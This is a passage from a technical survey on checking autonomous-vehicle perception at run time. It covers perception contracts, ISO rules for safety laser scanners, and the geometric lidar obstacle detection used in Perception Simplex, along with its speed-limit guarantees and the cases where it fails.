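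Rules like this catch instability. Another rule forbids an object to change class. The KITTI rider's label broke it within 0.08 s by switching from cyclist to pedestrian, then switched back in the next frame. The Uber test car's software had the same weakness. Under a third rule, a confidently detected object can disappear away from the edge of the image only if another object is hiding it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied this rule to KITTI's own labels and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 recordings, so even the labels that engineers train and test against contain errors.

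The weakness is that most of these formulas assume the detector always detects objects. A rule about every object on the list holds automatically when the list is empty, just as the RSS distance rule sets no limit when no car is listed. The pedestrian rule above held for the six KITTI frames only because no pedestrian in them scored above 0.8.

Some rules can reveal a missed object once it is detected. In one recording, a car visible to the camera had no lidar points on it in one frame and was not labelled until the next. A rule that any approaching car must have been present in the previous frame flags this miss. In the Philadelphia crash, a similar rule for stationary vehicles would have raised an alarm only 0.4 s before impact, when the Elantra first appeared in the output.

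A newer approach avoids the object list. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies temporal rules directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its sensor data. The monitor agreed closely with the ground truth in several robot manipulation tasks. But the embeddings are also learned, so the monitor cannot distinguish between scenes to which the network gives nearly the same embedding.

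### Perception contracts

Dean and colleagues' safety condition needs a bound on perception error, but engineers have to obtain that bound from somewhere. A perception contract states which errors a particular controller can tolerate. Astorga and colleagues begin with a controller that engineers have proved safe under perfect perception. The proof supplies an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If $p$ is the true situation and $\hat{p}$ is the network's estimate, a contract $PC$ must satisfy

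$$c \in \text{Inv} \;\text{ and }\; PC(p, \hat{p}) \;\Rightarrow\; c' \in \text{Inv}$$

where $c$ is the current state and $c'$ is the state after the controller has acted on $\hat{p}$. The safety proof is by induction. The system starts inside the invariant, and each action based on an acceptable estimate keeps it there. If every estimate meets the contract, and the engineers' model of the environment covers everything the real one can do, the system stays safe.

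The tolerable error depends on the situation. A car in the middle of its lane can misjudge its position by more than a car at the edge. For a simulated car between 0.6 and 1.2 m left of the centre line and pointing back towards it, Astorga and colleagues' software produced this contract:

- if $y + \theta + d + \psi \ge 0.163$, then $y + \theta - \psi \ge 0.859$ and $y + \theta + d + \psi < 0.415$;
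- otherwise, $\theta + \psi < 0.132$.

Here $y$ and $\theta$ are the car's true distance from the line in metres and its heading in radians, while $d$ and $\psi$ are the network's estimates with the signs reversed. Suppose the car is 1.0 m from the line with a heading of −0.12. If the network puts it at 0.9 m with a heading of −0.15, the first sum is 0.13, so the second condition applies. $\theta + \psi$ is 0.03, and the estimate is acceptable. If the network instead puts the car at 0.5 m with the same heading estimate, the first sum rises to 0.53, and the estimate breaks the contract by exceeding the limit of 0.415.

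Few people could write such a formula by hand, so the software proposes one that fits the network's behaviour on sample images. A solver then searches for a case in which the formula would let the car leave the invariant, and if it finds one, the software tries again. Astorga and colleagues used 24,144 simulated images, divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions, and tested the contracts on 800 simulated drives. In regions where all the training estimates had been safe, the contracts correctly sorted about 99.9% of new estimates into safe and unsafe. Elsewhere, they sorted 80% to 89% correctly. The network itself was unsafe in some situations, and a car at the edge of the road facing away from the centre often drove off it.

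Engineers can prove that the car is safe if the network meets its contract. They can only test whether the network does meet it, because a proof would require the missing definition of which images belong to which situation. Checking an estimate against the contract also requires the true position, so Astorga and colleagues suggest run-time monitoring in places with extra sensors that measure it.

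*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies perception contracts to automatic landing and raises an apparent circularity. Engineers need to know which states the aircraft can reach before they can write a contract for them, but those states depend on how well perception works. An invariant resolves this because it contains every state the aircraft can reach while the contract holds.

Contracts can also show where a system should not operate. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, studied a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 km out. Their algorithm starts with a wide range of lighting or snow and narrows it until the contract guarantees that the aircraft converges on its approach path. The evidence that the network meets the contract is statistical. To know with confidence $1-\delta$ that the true success rate is at most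 $\epsilon$ below the measured one, Li and colleagues need

$$n = \frac{-\ln \delta}{2\epsilon^2}$$

sample images. For 99% confidence and a gap of one percentage point, that is about 23,000. For a gap of one in a million, it is 2.3 trillion. If the network never fails in testing, sharper statistics bring this down to about 4.6 million, but the samples must still match the conditions in which the aircraft will fly.

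*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a statistical bound on perception error for each region of the state space. It takes the largest error on each test run within a region, then uses a high percentile of those errors as the bound. With five regions and a total allowance of 5%, each region gets 1%, so each bound is the 99th percentile.

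### Contracts that work on the road

A guard has no access to the true situation, but it can reverse the contract and work out which situations could have produced the network's output. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained software to output a set of values that contains the true one with high probability. Using this software, a quadcopter landed safely on a pad despite perception errors that made the ordinary controller fail.

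Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply this to simulated cruise control and lane keeping. If the network reports a car 30 m ahead, and the contract allows a true distance of 22 to 35 m, the controller acts as though the car were 22 m away. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. In the 45 that involved fog and rain, the car always crashed or left its lane without the correction, but completed 33 safely with it. Those 33 trips took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

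The other 12 failed because the true situation lay outside the set. A second neural network had learned the set from about 5,000 examples. On new data, the set included the true situation only 91.2% of the time, but the method's safety proof assumes it always does.

In principle, the same reasoning covers missed objects. Suppose engineers could show that a detector never misses a car closer than 60 m in a certain kind of fog. An empty list of detections would then mean no car is closer than 60 m, and the guard could cap the speed at 24 m/s, as in the earlier fog example. But that is a strong guarantee for a neural network, and Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the set from data to fall short of it.

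### Limiting the requirement to possible collisions

Most objects around a car cannot affect its safety in the next few seconds, so a perception requirement can leave them out. Let $Z$ be the area in which missing an obstacle could lead to a collision. Every real obstacle in $Z$ must then match an entry on the object list, with a position error of at most $\delta$.

For stationary obstacles, $Z$ is the strip of road the car needs to stop, about 101 m long in the motorway example and slightly wider than the car. Moving road users make it much larger. The car takes 5.8 s to stop, during which a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers almost 9 m and a cyclist at 6 m/s covers 35 m. The width the zone needs therefore depends on what kinds of road user might be there, and engineers must either rely on perception for that information or assume the fastest.

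Aslam and colleagues' monitor uses a zone of this kind. Their safety requirement is that perception must consistently detect the objects inside it using at least two sources of sensor data. A guard can check this requirement because it tests whether the sources agree rather than whether they are correct, but the sources could still miss the same object.

A zone also leaves "obstacle" undefined, so someone still has to decide whether a plastic bag, a cloud of spray or a fallen branch counts as one.

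### Safety laser scanners

Driverless trucks in factories and warehouses avoid that decision by stopping for anything. A safety laser scanner near the floor sweeps a beam across the area ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers store a protective field in the scanner, which stops the truck when it measures any object inside that field, without classifying the object. These scanners typically reach performance level d, the second highest of five levels in ISO 13849, a standard for safety controls on machinery.

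ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, uses two test cylinders as a checkable substitute for the word "person". One stands upright and is 70 mm across, about as thick as a lower leg. The other lies on the floor and is 200 mm across. An inspector can put them in front of a truck and see whether it stops in time.

For a scanner that guards a fixed machine, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

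$$S = K\,T + C$$

where $K$ is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, $T$ is the total time that the scanner and machine take to stop the hazard, and $C$ allows for a person's reach. With a beam 0.2 m above the floor, $C$ is 1.12 m. If the machine stops in 0.5 s, the field must extend $1.6 \times 0.5 + 1.12$, or 1.92 m.

On a truck the hazard itself moves, so manufacturers' manuals start from the stopping distance and add supplements:

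$$S = v\,(t_s + t_c) + \frac{v^2}{2b} + Z_m + Z_g + Z_b$$

Here $v$ is the truck's speed, $b$ is its braking, and $t_s$ and $t_c$ are the response times of the scanner and the truck's controls. The supplements cover measurement error ($Z_m$), low ground clearance that could trap a foot ($Z_g$) and worn brakes ($Z_b$).

A truck travelling at 1.5 m/s, with a scanner that responds in 0.1 s and controls that respond in 0.2 s, covers 0.45 m before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 m/s², it travels another 1.13 m before it stops. Adding 0.10 m for measurement error, 0.15 m for ground clearance and 10% of the braking distance for wear gives a protective field of 1.94 m. At half the speed, the field shrinks to 0.78 m. Trucks switch to shorter fields when they slow down, which lets them work in narrow aisles.

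The guard is simple because the site is simple. The truck moves slowly enough that a detection field a few metres long gives it room to stop, and the floor is flat enough for a horizontal beam to stay above it. Stopping is also safe almost everywhere, so a false alarm only delays work by a few seconds. But the scanner checks only one thin layer of space, so it can miss a tabletop or the raised forks of another truck, which are above the beam.

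### The same calculation at motorway speed

For the car on the motorway, the same formula gives a response distance of 16 m and a braking distance of 85.3 m. Adding 8.5 m for brake wear and the same 0.25 m for measurement error and ground clearance gives a field of about 110 m. The car is 21 times faster than the truck and brakes six times harder, but its field is 57 times longer because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Protective fields on industrial scanners usually reach less than 10 m.

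A flat beam no longer works at that distance. If the scanner is 0.2 m above the ground, the truck has to tilt forward by about 6 degrees before its beam hits the floor inside its field, while the car has to tilt by only 0.1 degrees. The road also curves. In a gentle dip with a radius of 10 km, the surface 110 m ahead is $110^2/(2 \times 10{,}000)$, or 0.6 m, above the line the car is pointing along. The guard then needs a model of the road surface to tell the road from an obstacle, and that model can be wrong.

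Stopping for anything in the field would also make normal traffic impossible, because cars at this speed usually drive much less than 110 m apart. To allow the 43 m gap from the earlier RSS example, the guard has to track the other car's speed as well as its distance.

False alarms become dangerous too. If 100,000 lidar measurements a second fall inside the field and one in a billion is false, the car would brake hard for no reason about once every three hours. Industrial scanners reduce such alarms by waiting for an object to appear in several consecutive scans. At motorway speed, each extra scan takes 0.04 s and adds 1.3 m to the field.

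### Properties that engineers can specify so far

| Property | Statement that a guard could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied space | Nothing solid rises above the road surface within the stopping distance | Dark, low or hidden objects, and errors in the road model |
| Distance and speed | The measurement error stays below a stated bound | Rare large errors, which testing may not reveal |
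| Object type | Only consistency, such as a class that does not keep changing | No definition of the correct class over sensor data |
| Intention | Only assumed limits on movement, as in RSS | No sensor measures what a person is about to do |

Occupied space and measurement error are physical quantities, so engineers can state a requirement in metres and test it with a cylinder or a tape measure. The guard cannot measure its own error on the road, but it can apply a bound engineers established beforehand. Requirements on either quantity still depend on the sensor receiving a signal from the object.

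Object type has no comparable test. The evidence that a system classifies objects correctly is its accuracy on labelled pictures, and the labels depend on human judgement. Intention is even harder to check, because a person standing at the kerb may look the same whether they are about to cross or waiting for a bus.

A guard needs neither property if it only has to determine whether an obstacle exists, or to check the planner's evidence that the road is clear. But it then cannot distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size, and must brake equally hard for both.

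## Geometric obstacle detection as a check on learned detectors

A geometric detector finds obstacles from measured shape and distance, without recognising what they are. When it runs alongside a neural detector, it can report a solid object in the lane that the network has missed. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) designed a complete safety system around such a detector and worked out mathematically which obstacles it will always find. They chose to target missed objects after reviewing public investigation reports on four fatal crashes. In each crash, the driving software had failed to detect an obstacle or had discarded it: a truck, a semi-trailer, a roadside crash cushion and, in the Uber crash, a pedestrian.

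Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to perception. A mission layer, which is ordinary self-driving software with neural networks, drives the car. A safety layer processes the raw lidar data separately and can limit the car's speed or apply the brakes.

### What a collision check can leave out

To avoid a collision, software has to determine where the car cannot go, but it does not need to know what is in the way. Let $O_i$ be the area that obstacle $i$ occupies and $x_t$ the car's position at time $t$. Staying out of every obstacle is the same as staying out of their union:

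$$x_t \notin O_i \text{ for every } i \iff x_t \notin \bigcup_i O_i$$

The right-hand side contains no object types, and the detector does not have to separate one obstacle from the next. If it merges two parked cars into one obstacle, the vehicle can still avoid both. Object types remain useful to the planner, because a cyclist is more likely than a parked car to move in the next second.

Bansal and colleagues drop other details for similar reasons. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath, so in all other cases a view from above is enough. If the detector places an obstacle too close, the car brakes early but does not hit the obstacle as a result, so only errors that place it too far away need a strict limit. The detector can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle, because the car would reach the nearer one first. Each obstacle then reduces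 to a line on the road that the car must not cross. The argument about hidden objects is the weakest of these, since a child can run out from behind a parked van when the car is already too close to stop.

### How Depth Clustering works

The safety layer finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, an algorithm that Igor Bogoslavskyi and Cyrill Stachniss published in 2016. It involves no machine learning.

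The algorithm works on a range image, which is the grid of distances that a rotating lidar produces with each full turn. The grid has one row for each laser in the lidar's vertical stack and one column for each horizontal direction. Neighbouring points in the grid come from neighbouring directions, so the algorithm can compare them without searching the whole point cloud.

It then separates obstacles from the road, a step called ground removal. Starting at the bottom of each column, it takes successive pairs of points and calculates the slope of the line between them:

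$$\alpha = \arctan\frac{|\Delta z|}{|\Delta x|}$$

Here $\Delta z$ is the difference in height and $\Delta x$ the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If the slope changes by more than a threshold from one pair to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it in that column as obstacles. Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at 10°.

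Suppose the lidar is 2 m above the road and a large box stands 30 m away. A beam pointing 4.0° downwards reaches the road at 28.6 m. The next beam up, at 3.6°, hits the box 0.11 m above the road. The line between these points rises 0.11 m over 1.4 m, a slope of only 4.6°, so the algorithm still counts the point on the box as road. The beam at 3.2° hits the box 0.32 m above the road, directly over the previous point. The slope is now 90°, so the algorithm marks an obstacle.

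Two beams hitting a vertical surface are always enough to detect it when the road in front is flat. If the slope up to the lower point is $\alpha$, the slope changes by $\alpha$ there and by $90° - \alpha$ at the next point. At least one of these changes is 45° or more, far above the threshold. This argument is the core of the guarantee. An engineer can check it on paper, but no comparable argument exists for a neural detector.

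Finally, the algorithm groups obstacle points into clusters. Take two neighbouring points at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$, where $d_1$ is the longer, with an angle $\varphi$ between their beams. The algorithm calculates

$$\beta = \arctan\frac{d_2 \sin\varphi}{d_1 - d_2\cos\varphi}$$

A large $\beta$ means that the line joining the points runs across the beams, as it usually does on a single surface. A small $\beta$ means that the line runs almost along the beams, which suggests a gap between a near object and a far one. With beams 0.2° apart, points at 30.0 m and 30.1 m give 46°, while points at 30 m and 35 m give 1.2°, so a threshold of 10° would put only the first pair in the same cluster. *A Technical Survey and Evaluation of Traditional Point Cloud Clustering Methods* (2021) describes a version in which the search starts at one point and spreads to every neighbour that passes this test.

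The calculation can run on modest hardware. *No GPU?* (2022) cites a time of 10 ms to process a full 64-row lidar scan on one 2 GHz processor core. In Bansal and colleagues' system, geometric detection took 7 ms on average and 38 ms at worst, compared with 69 ms and 129 ms for the mission layer's neural segmentation.

### Comparing the two detectors

Whenever either detector produces new output, the safety layer checks each geometric obstacle. If the neural object list covers the obstacle, the safety layer leaves it to the planner. Otherwise, it uses the obstacle's speed and maximum possible acceleration to work out everywhere the obstacle could be before the car can stop. If that area overlaps the car's planned path, the safety layer brakes.

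This check is deliberately limited to detection errors. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the neural detector misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the neural detector lists the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the animal. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot judge that. The car would therefore still need a monitor such as RSS to catch planning errors.

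Some systems run both kinds of detector without using one to check the other. *HALO* (2025), a safety design for autonomous racing cars, feeds geometric lidar clusters, neural lidar detections and radar detections into one tracking filter. The clusters can supply an object that the network missed, but once the detections are merged, a monitor has no separate geometric result to compare with the object list.

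### From row spacing to a speed limit

How far away the detector can find an obstacle depends on how many lidar rows land on it. If neighbouring rows are $\Delta$ radians apart, the vertical gap between them at distance $x$ is about $x\Delta$. An obstacle as tall as $n$ of these gaps always has at least $n$ rows on it, wherever the rows happen to fall. If its solid part starts at a height $c$ above the road, as a car's bodywork does, its top must be at a height $y$ of at least

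$$y \ge n\Delta\,x + c$$

This is a detectability model of the form $y \ge ax + b$, with $a = n\Delta$ and $b = c$.

Suppose the rows are 0.2° apart, or 0.0035 radians, and the detector needs three of them on an obstacle 0.5 m tall that stands directly on the road. Then $a$ is 0.0105 and $b$ is zero, so the detector always finds the obstacle within $0.5/0.0105$, or about 48 m. With a 0.5 s response and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop in that distance if

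$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 48$$

which limits it to about 21 m/s, or 76 km/h. The same lidar gives different limits for other obstacles:

| Smallest obstacle the car must stop for | Range at which three rows always hit it | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 9.5 m | 29 km/h |
| 0.3 m | 29 m | 57 km/h |
| 0.5 m | 48 m | 76 km/h |
| 1.0 m | 95 m | 112 km/h |

Someone therefore has to decide which obstacles a car may fail to stop for. Bansal and colleagues suggest doing this through two regulations. One would set the smallest obstacle that automated cars must detect, and the other would require vehicles and structures on the road to be at least that tall. The second rule is easy to apply to cars and barriers, but no rule can control the size of objects that fall off lorries.

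With the stopped car on the motorway, the lidar's range would be a bigger difficulty than the obstacle's height. At 32 m/s, the approaching car needs about 101 m to stop. If the stopped car's bodywork starts 0.27 m above the road, its roof must be at least 1.33 m high for three lidar rows to land on the body at that distance, and most cars are slightly taller than that. But the roof lidar in the Waymo robotaxi recordings that Bansal and colleagues used had a range of 75 m, which would limit the approaching car to 27 m/s (98 km/h) however tall the obstacle was.

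### The published guarantee

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), earlier work by the same group, introduced the detectability model for Depth Clustering. Perception Simplex turns it into a general speed limit:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(BL)^2 + 2BD} - BL$$

Here $B$ is the car's braking, $L$ is the longest computing delay, and $D$ is the distance at which the detector always finds the obstacle, minus a safety margin. This is the same stopping calculation as before, solved for speed. Below this limit, Bansal and colleagues prove, the car never hits a stationary obstacle of the required height that the neural detector misses, provided that three conditions hold:

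- Every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a measurable signal.
- The obstacle is wide enough that it cannot fit between two columns of beams. For Waymo's roof lidar, whose columns are 0.136° apart, this means just under 18 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam reaches the road in front of the obstacle. The lowest beam of the same lidar, 2.18 m above the road, lands 6.7 m away, so anything closer needs another sensor.

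Further versions of the model allow for sloping obstacles, gaps underneath them, changes in the road's slope and small errors in measured distance. With Waymo's lidar, the exact minimum height stayed below 0.5 m throughout the 75 m range. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the model to air taxis. In its simplified version, two consecutive lidar returns from an obstacle guarantee detection if the other conditions hold.

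The analysis covers only ground removal. The complete program also filters out noise and draws boundaries around obstacles to reduce false alarms, but Bansal and colleagues leave the analysis of those steps to future work. A noise filter could therefore delete points that ground removal had correctly marked as an obstacle, and the proof would still hold.

### Tests on recorded and simulated drives

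The real-data test used 16 clear-weather scenes, chosen at random from the Waymo Open Dataset, with 98,224 labelled objects. It excluded objects too close for the roof lidar and objects the car could not hit before stopping, which left 7,565. An object counted as detected if its measured distance exceeded the true distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5%, and if the detection covered at least 75% of its width as seen from the car.

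An automatic comparison found 7,402 successes and 163 possible misses. The researchers checked the possible misses by eye and found that none were real. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or in the wrong place. The other 10 were successive frames of one vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into two pieces.

That is a strong result, though it rests partly on the researchers' own judgement of the 163 doubtful cases. The same vehicles appear in frame after frame, so the 7,565 cases are not independent. If they were, zero misses would show with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500, but the actual evidence is weaker. The labelled objects were mainly vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so the test provides little information about fallen cargo. It also did not count false alarms.

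For the simulations, Bansal and colleagues combined their safety layer with Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Each run started with the car moving at 5 to 40 m/s, 10 to 100 m behind a stationary vehicle. In some runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from the neural object list. In others, the car braked fully from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve. The total was 2,400 runs, including ordinary runs with neither change.

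The simulated lidar was coarse, with 32 rows about 1.3° apart on average. For the back of a saloon car, assumed to be 0.75 m high, the calculated speed limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). Below this limit, the car with the deleted object had the same outcomes as the car that braked immediately. Above it, the car with the deleted object crashed more often but still stopped safely in some runs.

The figure of 17.71 m/s depends on optimistic assumptions. The calculation assumes 0.01 s for computing, but the measured worst cases for detection and fault handling add up to 0.048 s, which lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 m/s. The assumed braking of 7.5 m/s² matters more. The calculation implies a detection range of about 21 m. With the 0.5 s response and 6 m/s² braking from the earlier examples, the same range would limit the car to about 13 m/s (47 km/h).

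### A monitor that scores height

The 2022 monitor from Intel also looks for lidar points that match no listed object, but it uses a score instead of Perception Simplex's proof. Buerkle and colleagues give each point a value from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to belong to an obstacle. Like Depth Clustering, their height filter follows each column upwards from the road. It uses the last point before a steep rise to estimate the road's height. Points at road level or high enough for the car to pass underneath score 0, and points clearly between these levels score 1. Points slightly above the road are ambiguous, so the filter scores them by slope.

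The monitor's two neural networks help judge doubtful points, which score between 0.5 and 0.9. One network uses lidar data to estimate whether an object occupies each 0.32 m square around the car. The other labels the pixels of a camera image.

In the Lyft recordings, the height filter alone had 15 misses and 41 false detections. Adding one of the networks reduced the misses to 9 without increasing the false detections. Adding both reduced the misses to 4 but produced 18 more false detections.

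The complete monitor also made the main detector's confidence threshold much less important. With the monitor, the system missed only 4 objects at each threshold from 0.1 to 0.8. At a threshold of 0.1, the monitor reduced false detections from 224 to 179 by identifying some ghost objects.

However, the lidar network's design closely follows that of PointPillars, the detector the monitor was checking, and both networks learned from the same recordings. They may therefore miss similar objects. The height filter does not share this weakness.

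### Camera methods

Cameras can also find obstacles without recognising them, but they have to calculate distance indirectly. A stereo system compares the positions of the same point in images from two cameras. The nearer the point, the greater the shift between the images. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $s$ the spacing between the cameras and $e$ the matching error in pixels, the distance error at distance $x$ is roughly

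$$\delta x \approx \frac{x^2 e}{f s}$$

A pair of stereo cameras 0.3 m apart, with a focal length of 1,500 pixels and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, has a distance error of 1.4 m at 50 m and 5.6 m at 100 m. Bansal and colleagues chose lidar partly because its error grows only in proportion to distance. Stereo matching also needs visible texture, so it works poorly on a blank trailer or in the dark.

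Stixels simplify a stereo image by representing obstacles as upright sticks. The software divides the image into narrow vertical strips, finds where the road ends in each one, and records the distance and height of the obstacle standing there. A few hundred sticks can describe all the nearest obstacles in a scene, whatever kind of objects they are. The original method calculated the sticks using geometry, but in later versions a neural network predicts them from a single camera.

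Intel's 2021 monitor compared the object list with an occupancy grid, a map of cells that records occupied space. Software can fill such a grid from lidar distances using fixed rules, but a camera-based grid usually comes from a neural network trained to predict occupied space from images. The camera-based grid is a useful addition to a detector because it can mark an overturned truck that fits none of the detector's categories. However, the network still relies on appearance, so it can mistake a white trailer for bright sky.

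| Method | Source of distance | Learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Clustering | Lidar | No |
| Height filter in Buerkle and colleagues' monitor | Lidar | No |
| Lidar grid network in the same monitor | Lidar | Yes |
| Classical stereo and stixels built on it | Matching between two cameras | No |
| Stixels from one camera | Appearance | Yes |
| Camera occupancy grid | Appearance, often from several cameras | Yes |

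A learned grid does not need object categories, but engineers still have no formula for which obstacles it will always detect. Classical stereo might allow such a formula, with extra conditions on light and texture.

### Obstacles and conditions that defeat the geometry

Depth Clustering separates objects from the ground by a sudden change in slope, so it cannot detect an object whose surface rises more gently than its threshold. It would classify a sheet of plywood lying at 8° as road. Lowering the threshold would let it detect the plywood but would also make it falsely flag more ramps as obstacles. Long, steady hills don't affect the result, because only a change in slope between the car and the obstacle does.

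Thin objects can fit between the beams. Rows 0.2° apart are about 10 cm apart at 30 m, so a horizontal chain 2 cm thick may have no points on it. The gap shrinks to 2 cm only at 5.7 m, and a car with the braking and response time used above can stop within that distance only from speeds below about 21 km/h. Farther away, the chain may sag across a row and produce a few isolated points, but a noise filter could remove them.

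Holes are hard to detect for a similar reason. From 2.2 m above the road and 30 m away, a beam that just clears the near edge of a hole 1 m long hits the far wall only 7 cm below the surface. That is less than the gap between rows, so the sensor may take no measurements inside the hole. A hole has no height, so the detectability model does not apply.

Lidar has a shorter range on dark surfaces because they reflect less light. Under ideal conditions, the returning signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a surface that reflects a quarter as much light can be measured only half as far away. A lidar that can measure a surface of 20% reflectivity at 75 m can measure one of 5% only to about 37 m. Some beams that hit dark objects therefore return nothing and leave gaps in the range image. *No GPU?* describes how Depth Clustering handles small gaps by searching a few points farther away,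 but this does not help if the whole object returns no signal. A monitor could treat missing points as possible obstacles, but wet roads also reflect beams away from the sensor and would cause false alarms.

Mirrors can have the opposite effect. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), reflections created phantom obstacles in the lidar data used by a planner that stops for any obstacle in its path.

As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that lidar loses 90% of its range in haze and 99% in dense fog, based on typical figures for how quickly air absorbs and scatters the light. A 75 m range would fall to 7.5 m in haze, enough to stop from about 25 km/h. In dense fog it would fall to 0.75 m, too short for the roof lidar to measure any road in front of the car, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The car would need another system to detect the fog and lower the speed limit in time.

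Snow and spray can also look solid, as spray did in Buerkle and colleagues' tests. Software can discard small or short-lived groups of points, but a distant pedestrian may also produce only a few points.

The geometric detector removes the dependence on learned software but not on the sensor, so a faulty or dirty lidar can disable both detectors if the neural network also uses it. *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that no sensor fails. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), only the learned controller uses the camera, and the monitor relies on lidar without any learned processing. Its lidar processing reduces the point cloud to three distances, measured straight ahead and 45° to the left and right. This is easy to verify but leaves out most of the vehicle's surroundings.

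### Crossing traffic

The Perception Simplex guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. Crossing traffic is harder because an obstacle can enter the car's path when the car is already too close to stop in time. The monitor would have to measure the speed and direction of approaching road users well before they reached the lane, which takes several scans.

In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) tested how well a simple obstacle monitor works at low speed. Their experimental vehicle has a separate lidar near the ground and a small computer that can apply the brakes. The main system gives the monitor its planned path, and the monitor looks for obstacles only in the corridor the vehicle's body will pass through.

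The shape of that corridor matters on tight bends. Pan and colleagues simulated a vehicle travelling at up to 30 km/h with an obstacle at the corridor's outer edge. With the full corridor, the monitor detected the obstacle in every run and the vehicle never crashed. When the monitor used a parallelogram instead, it still detected the obstacle in every run, but often too late, and the vehicle crashed in 36% of runs. When it used a strip that followed only the vehicle's rear corners, it missed the obstacle in 58% of runs.

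A separate simulation tested the monitor's braking decisions. It gave the monitor object positions with added noise, so it did not test whether lidar would find the objects. In scenarios where the vehicle ahead braked, the monitor failed to act in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. All 75 were slow approaches to a vehicle that had already stopped.

For small, pedestrian-sized targets crossing at 0.5 to 3 m/s, the monitor issued no brake command in 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions. It braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of the runs without a collision. Pan and colleagues chose settings that keep false interventions rare, and expect the main system to handle pedestrians it can detect earlier.

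Even the 24.2% understates the difficulty. It excludes another 93,840 collisions (73% of all crossing collisions) that the vehicle could not have avoided even by braking on the first scan in which the target entered the corridor. A monitor that watched a wider area could prevent some of them, but it would also have to predict which people beside the road were about to cross.

The monitor's commands also came late, on average 0.35 s before the impact would have happened. The simulated brakes took 0.2 s to begin working and another 0.15 s to reach full force, so many of the commands counted as successes probably reduced the speed of the impact without preventing it.

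### Too much braking, and lane data as a remedy

A detector that treats every solid object as a threat can also cause stops for objects the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex*, by much of the same group as Perception Simplex, measures this in the CARLA simulator. The researchers put a stationary obstacle in the next lane and made the neural detector miss it. Without a safety layer, the car passed the obstacle in all 10 runs. With Perception Simplex, it completed only 1 run in 10 and made an unnecessary emergency stop in the rest.

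*Synergistic Simplex* reduces these stops by giving the safety layer the lane boundaries that the neural network detects. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. With this change, the car completed 7 of the 10 runs, again without a collision.

The safety layer can also send the missed obstacle's position back to the planner, which can then choose another path before braking. A separate test of this used a different simulator and an obstacle in the car's own lane. In 29 of 39 runs, the car changed lanes early enough to finish.

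Using learned lane data brings back some of the dependence the geometric detector was meant to remove. *Synergistic Simplex* permits it only if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. The paper argues that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, like a car with faulty brakes. It also shows that if both detectors fail, the risk of an accident may be higher than with Perception Simplex, but never higher than without a safety layer.

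But the rule concerns only the flow of data between the two detectors and does not make their errors independent. In the CARLA tests, one neural model produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. An unusual scene could cause that model to miss a stopped car and misplace the lane boundary. The safety layer would then treat the car as in the next lane and not brake.

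## Checking evidence from the planner instead of perceiving again

A geometric detector gives the monitor its own perception software. Jackson and colleagues considered and rejected that approach for Certified Control. In their design, the planner's side must send the monitor sensor readings that show the road ahead is clear, and the monitor does no perception itself. The car brakes if those readings are missing or inadequate.

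### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is simple enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous, and a sensitive one prevents collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions. Verification allows very little complexity. For example, the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 10,000 lines of code, ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years.

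A monitor can have any two of these properties. A monitor that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive. Automatic emergency braking is fairly tolerant, but it may brake too late to prevent a crash. An RSS monitor that uses the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive but not verifiable.

Snow shows why a simplified perception system has trouble achieving all three. Lidar pulses reflect off snowflakes, so an empty road in a snowstorm produces many nearby points. A simple monitor could brake whenever the share of nearby points passes a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, heavy snow would stop the car on an empty road. At 90%, the car would keep going in snow, but it would also drive into a motorcycle, which fills only a small part of the view. A filter that separates snowflakes from solid objects would solve this but make the monitor much harder to verify.

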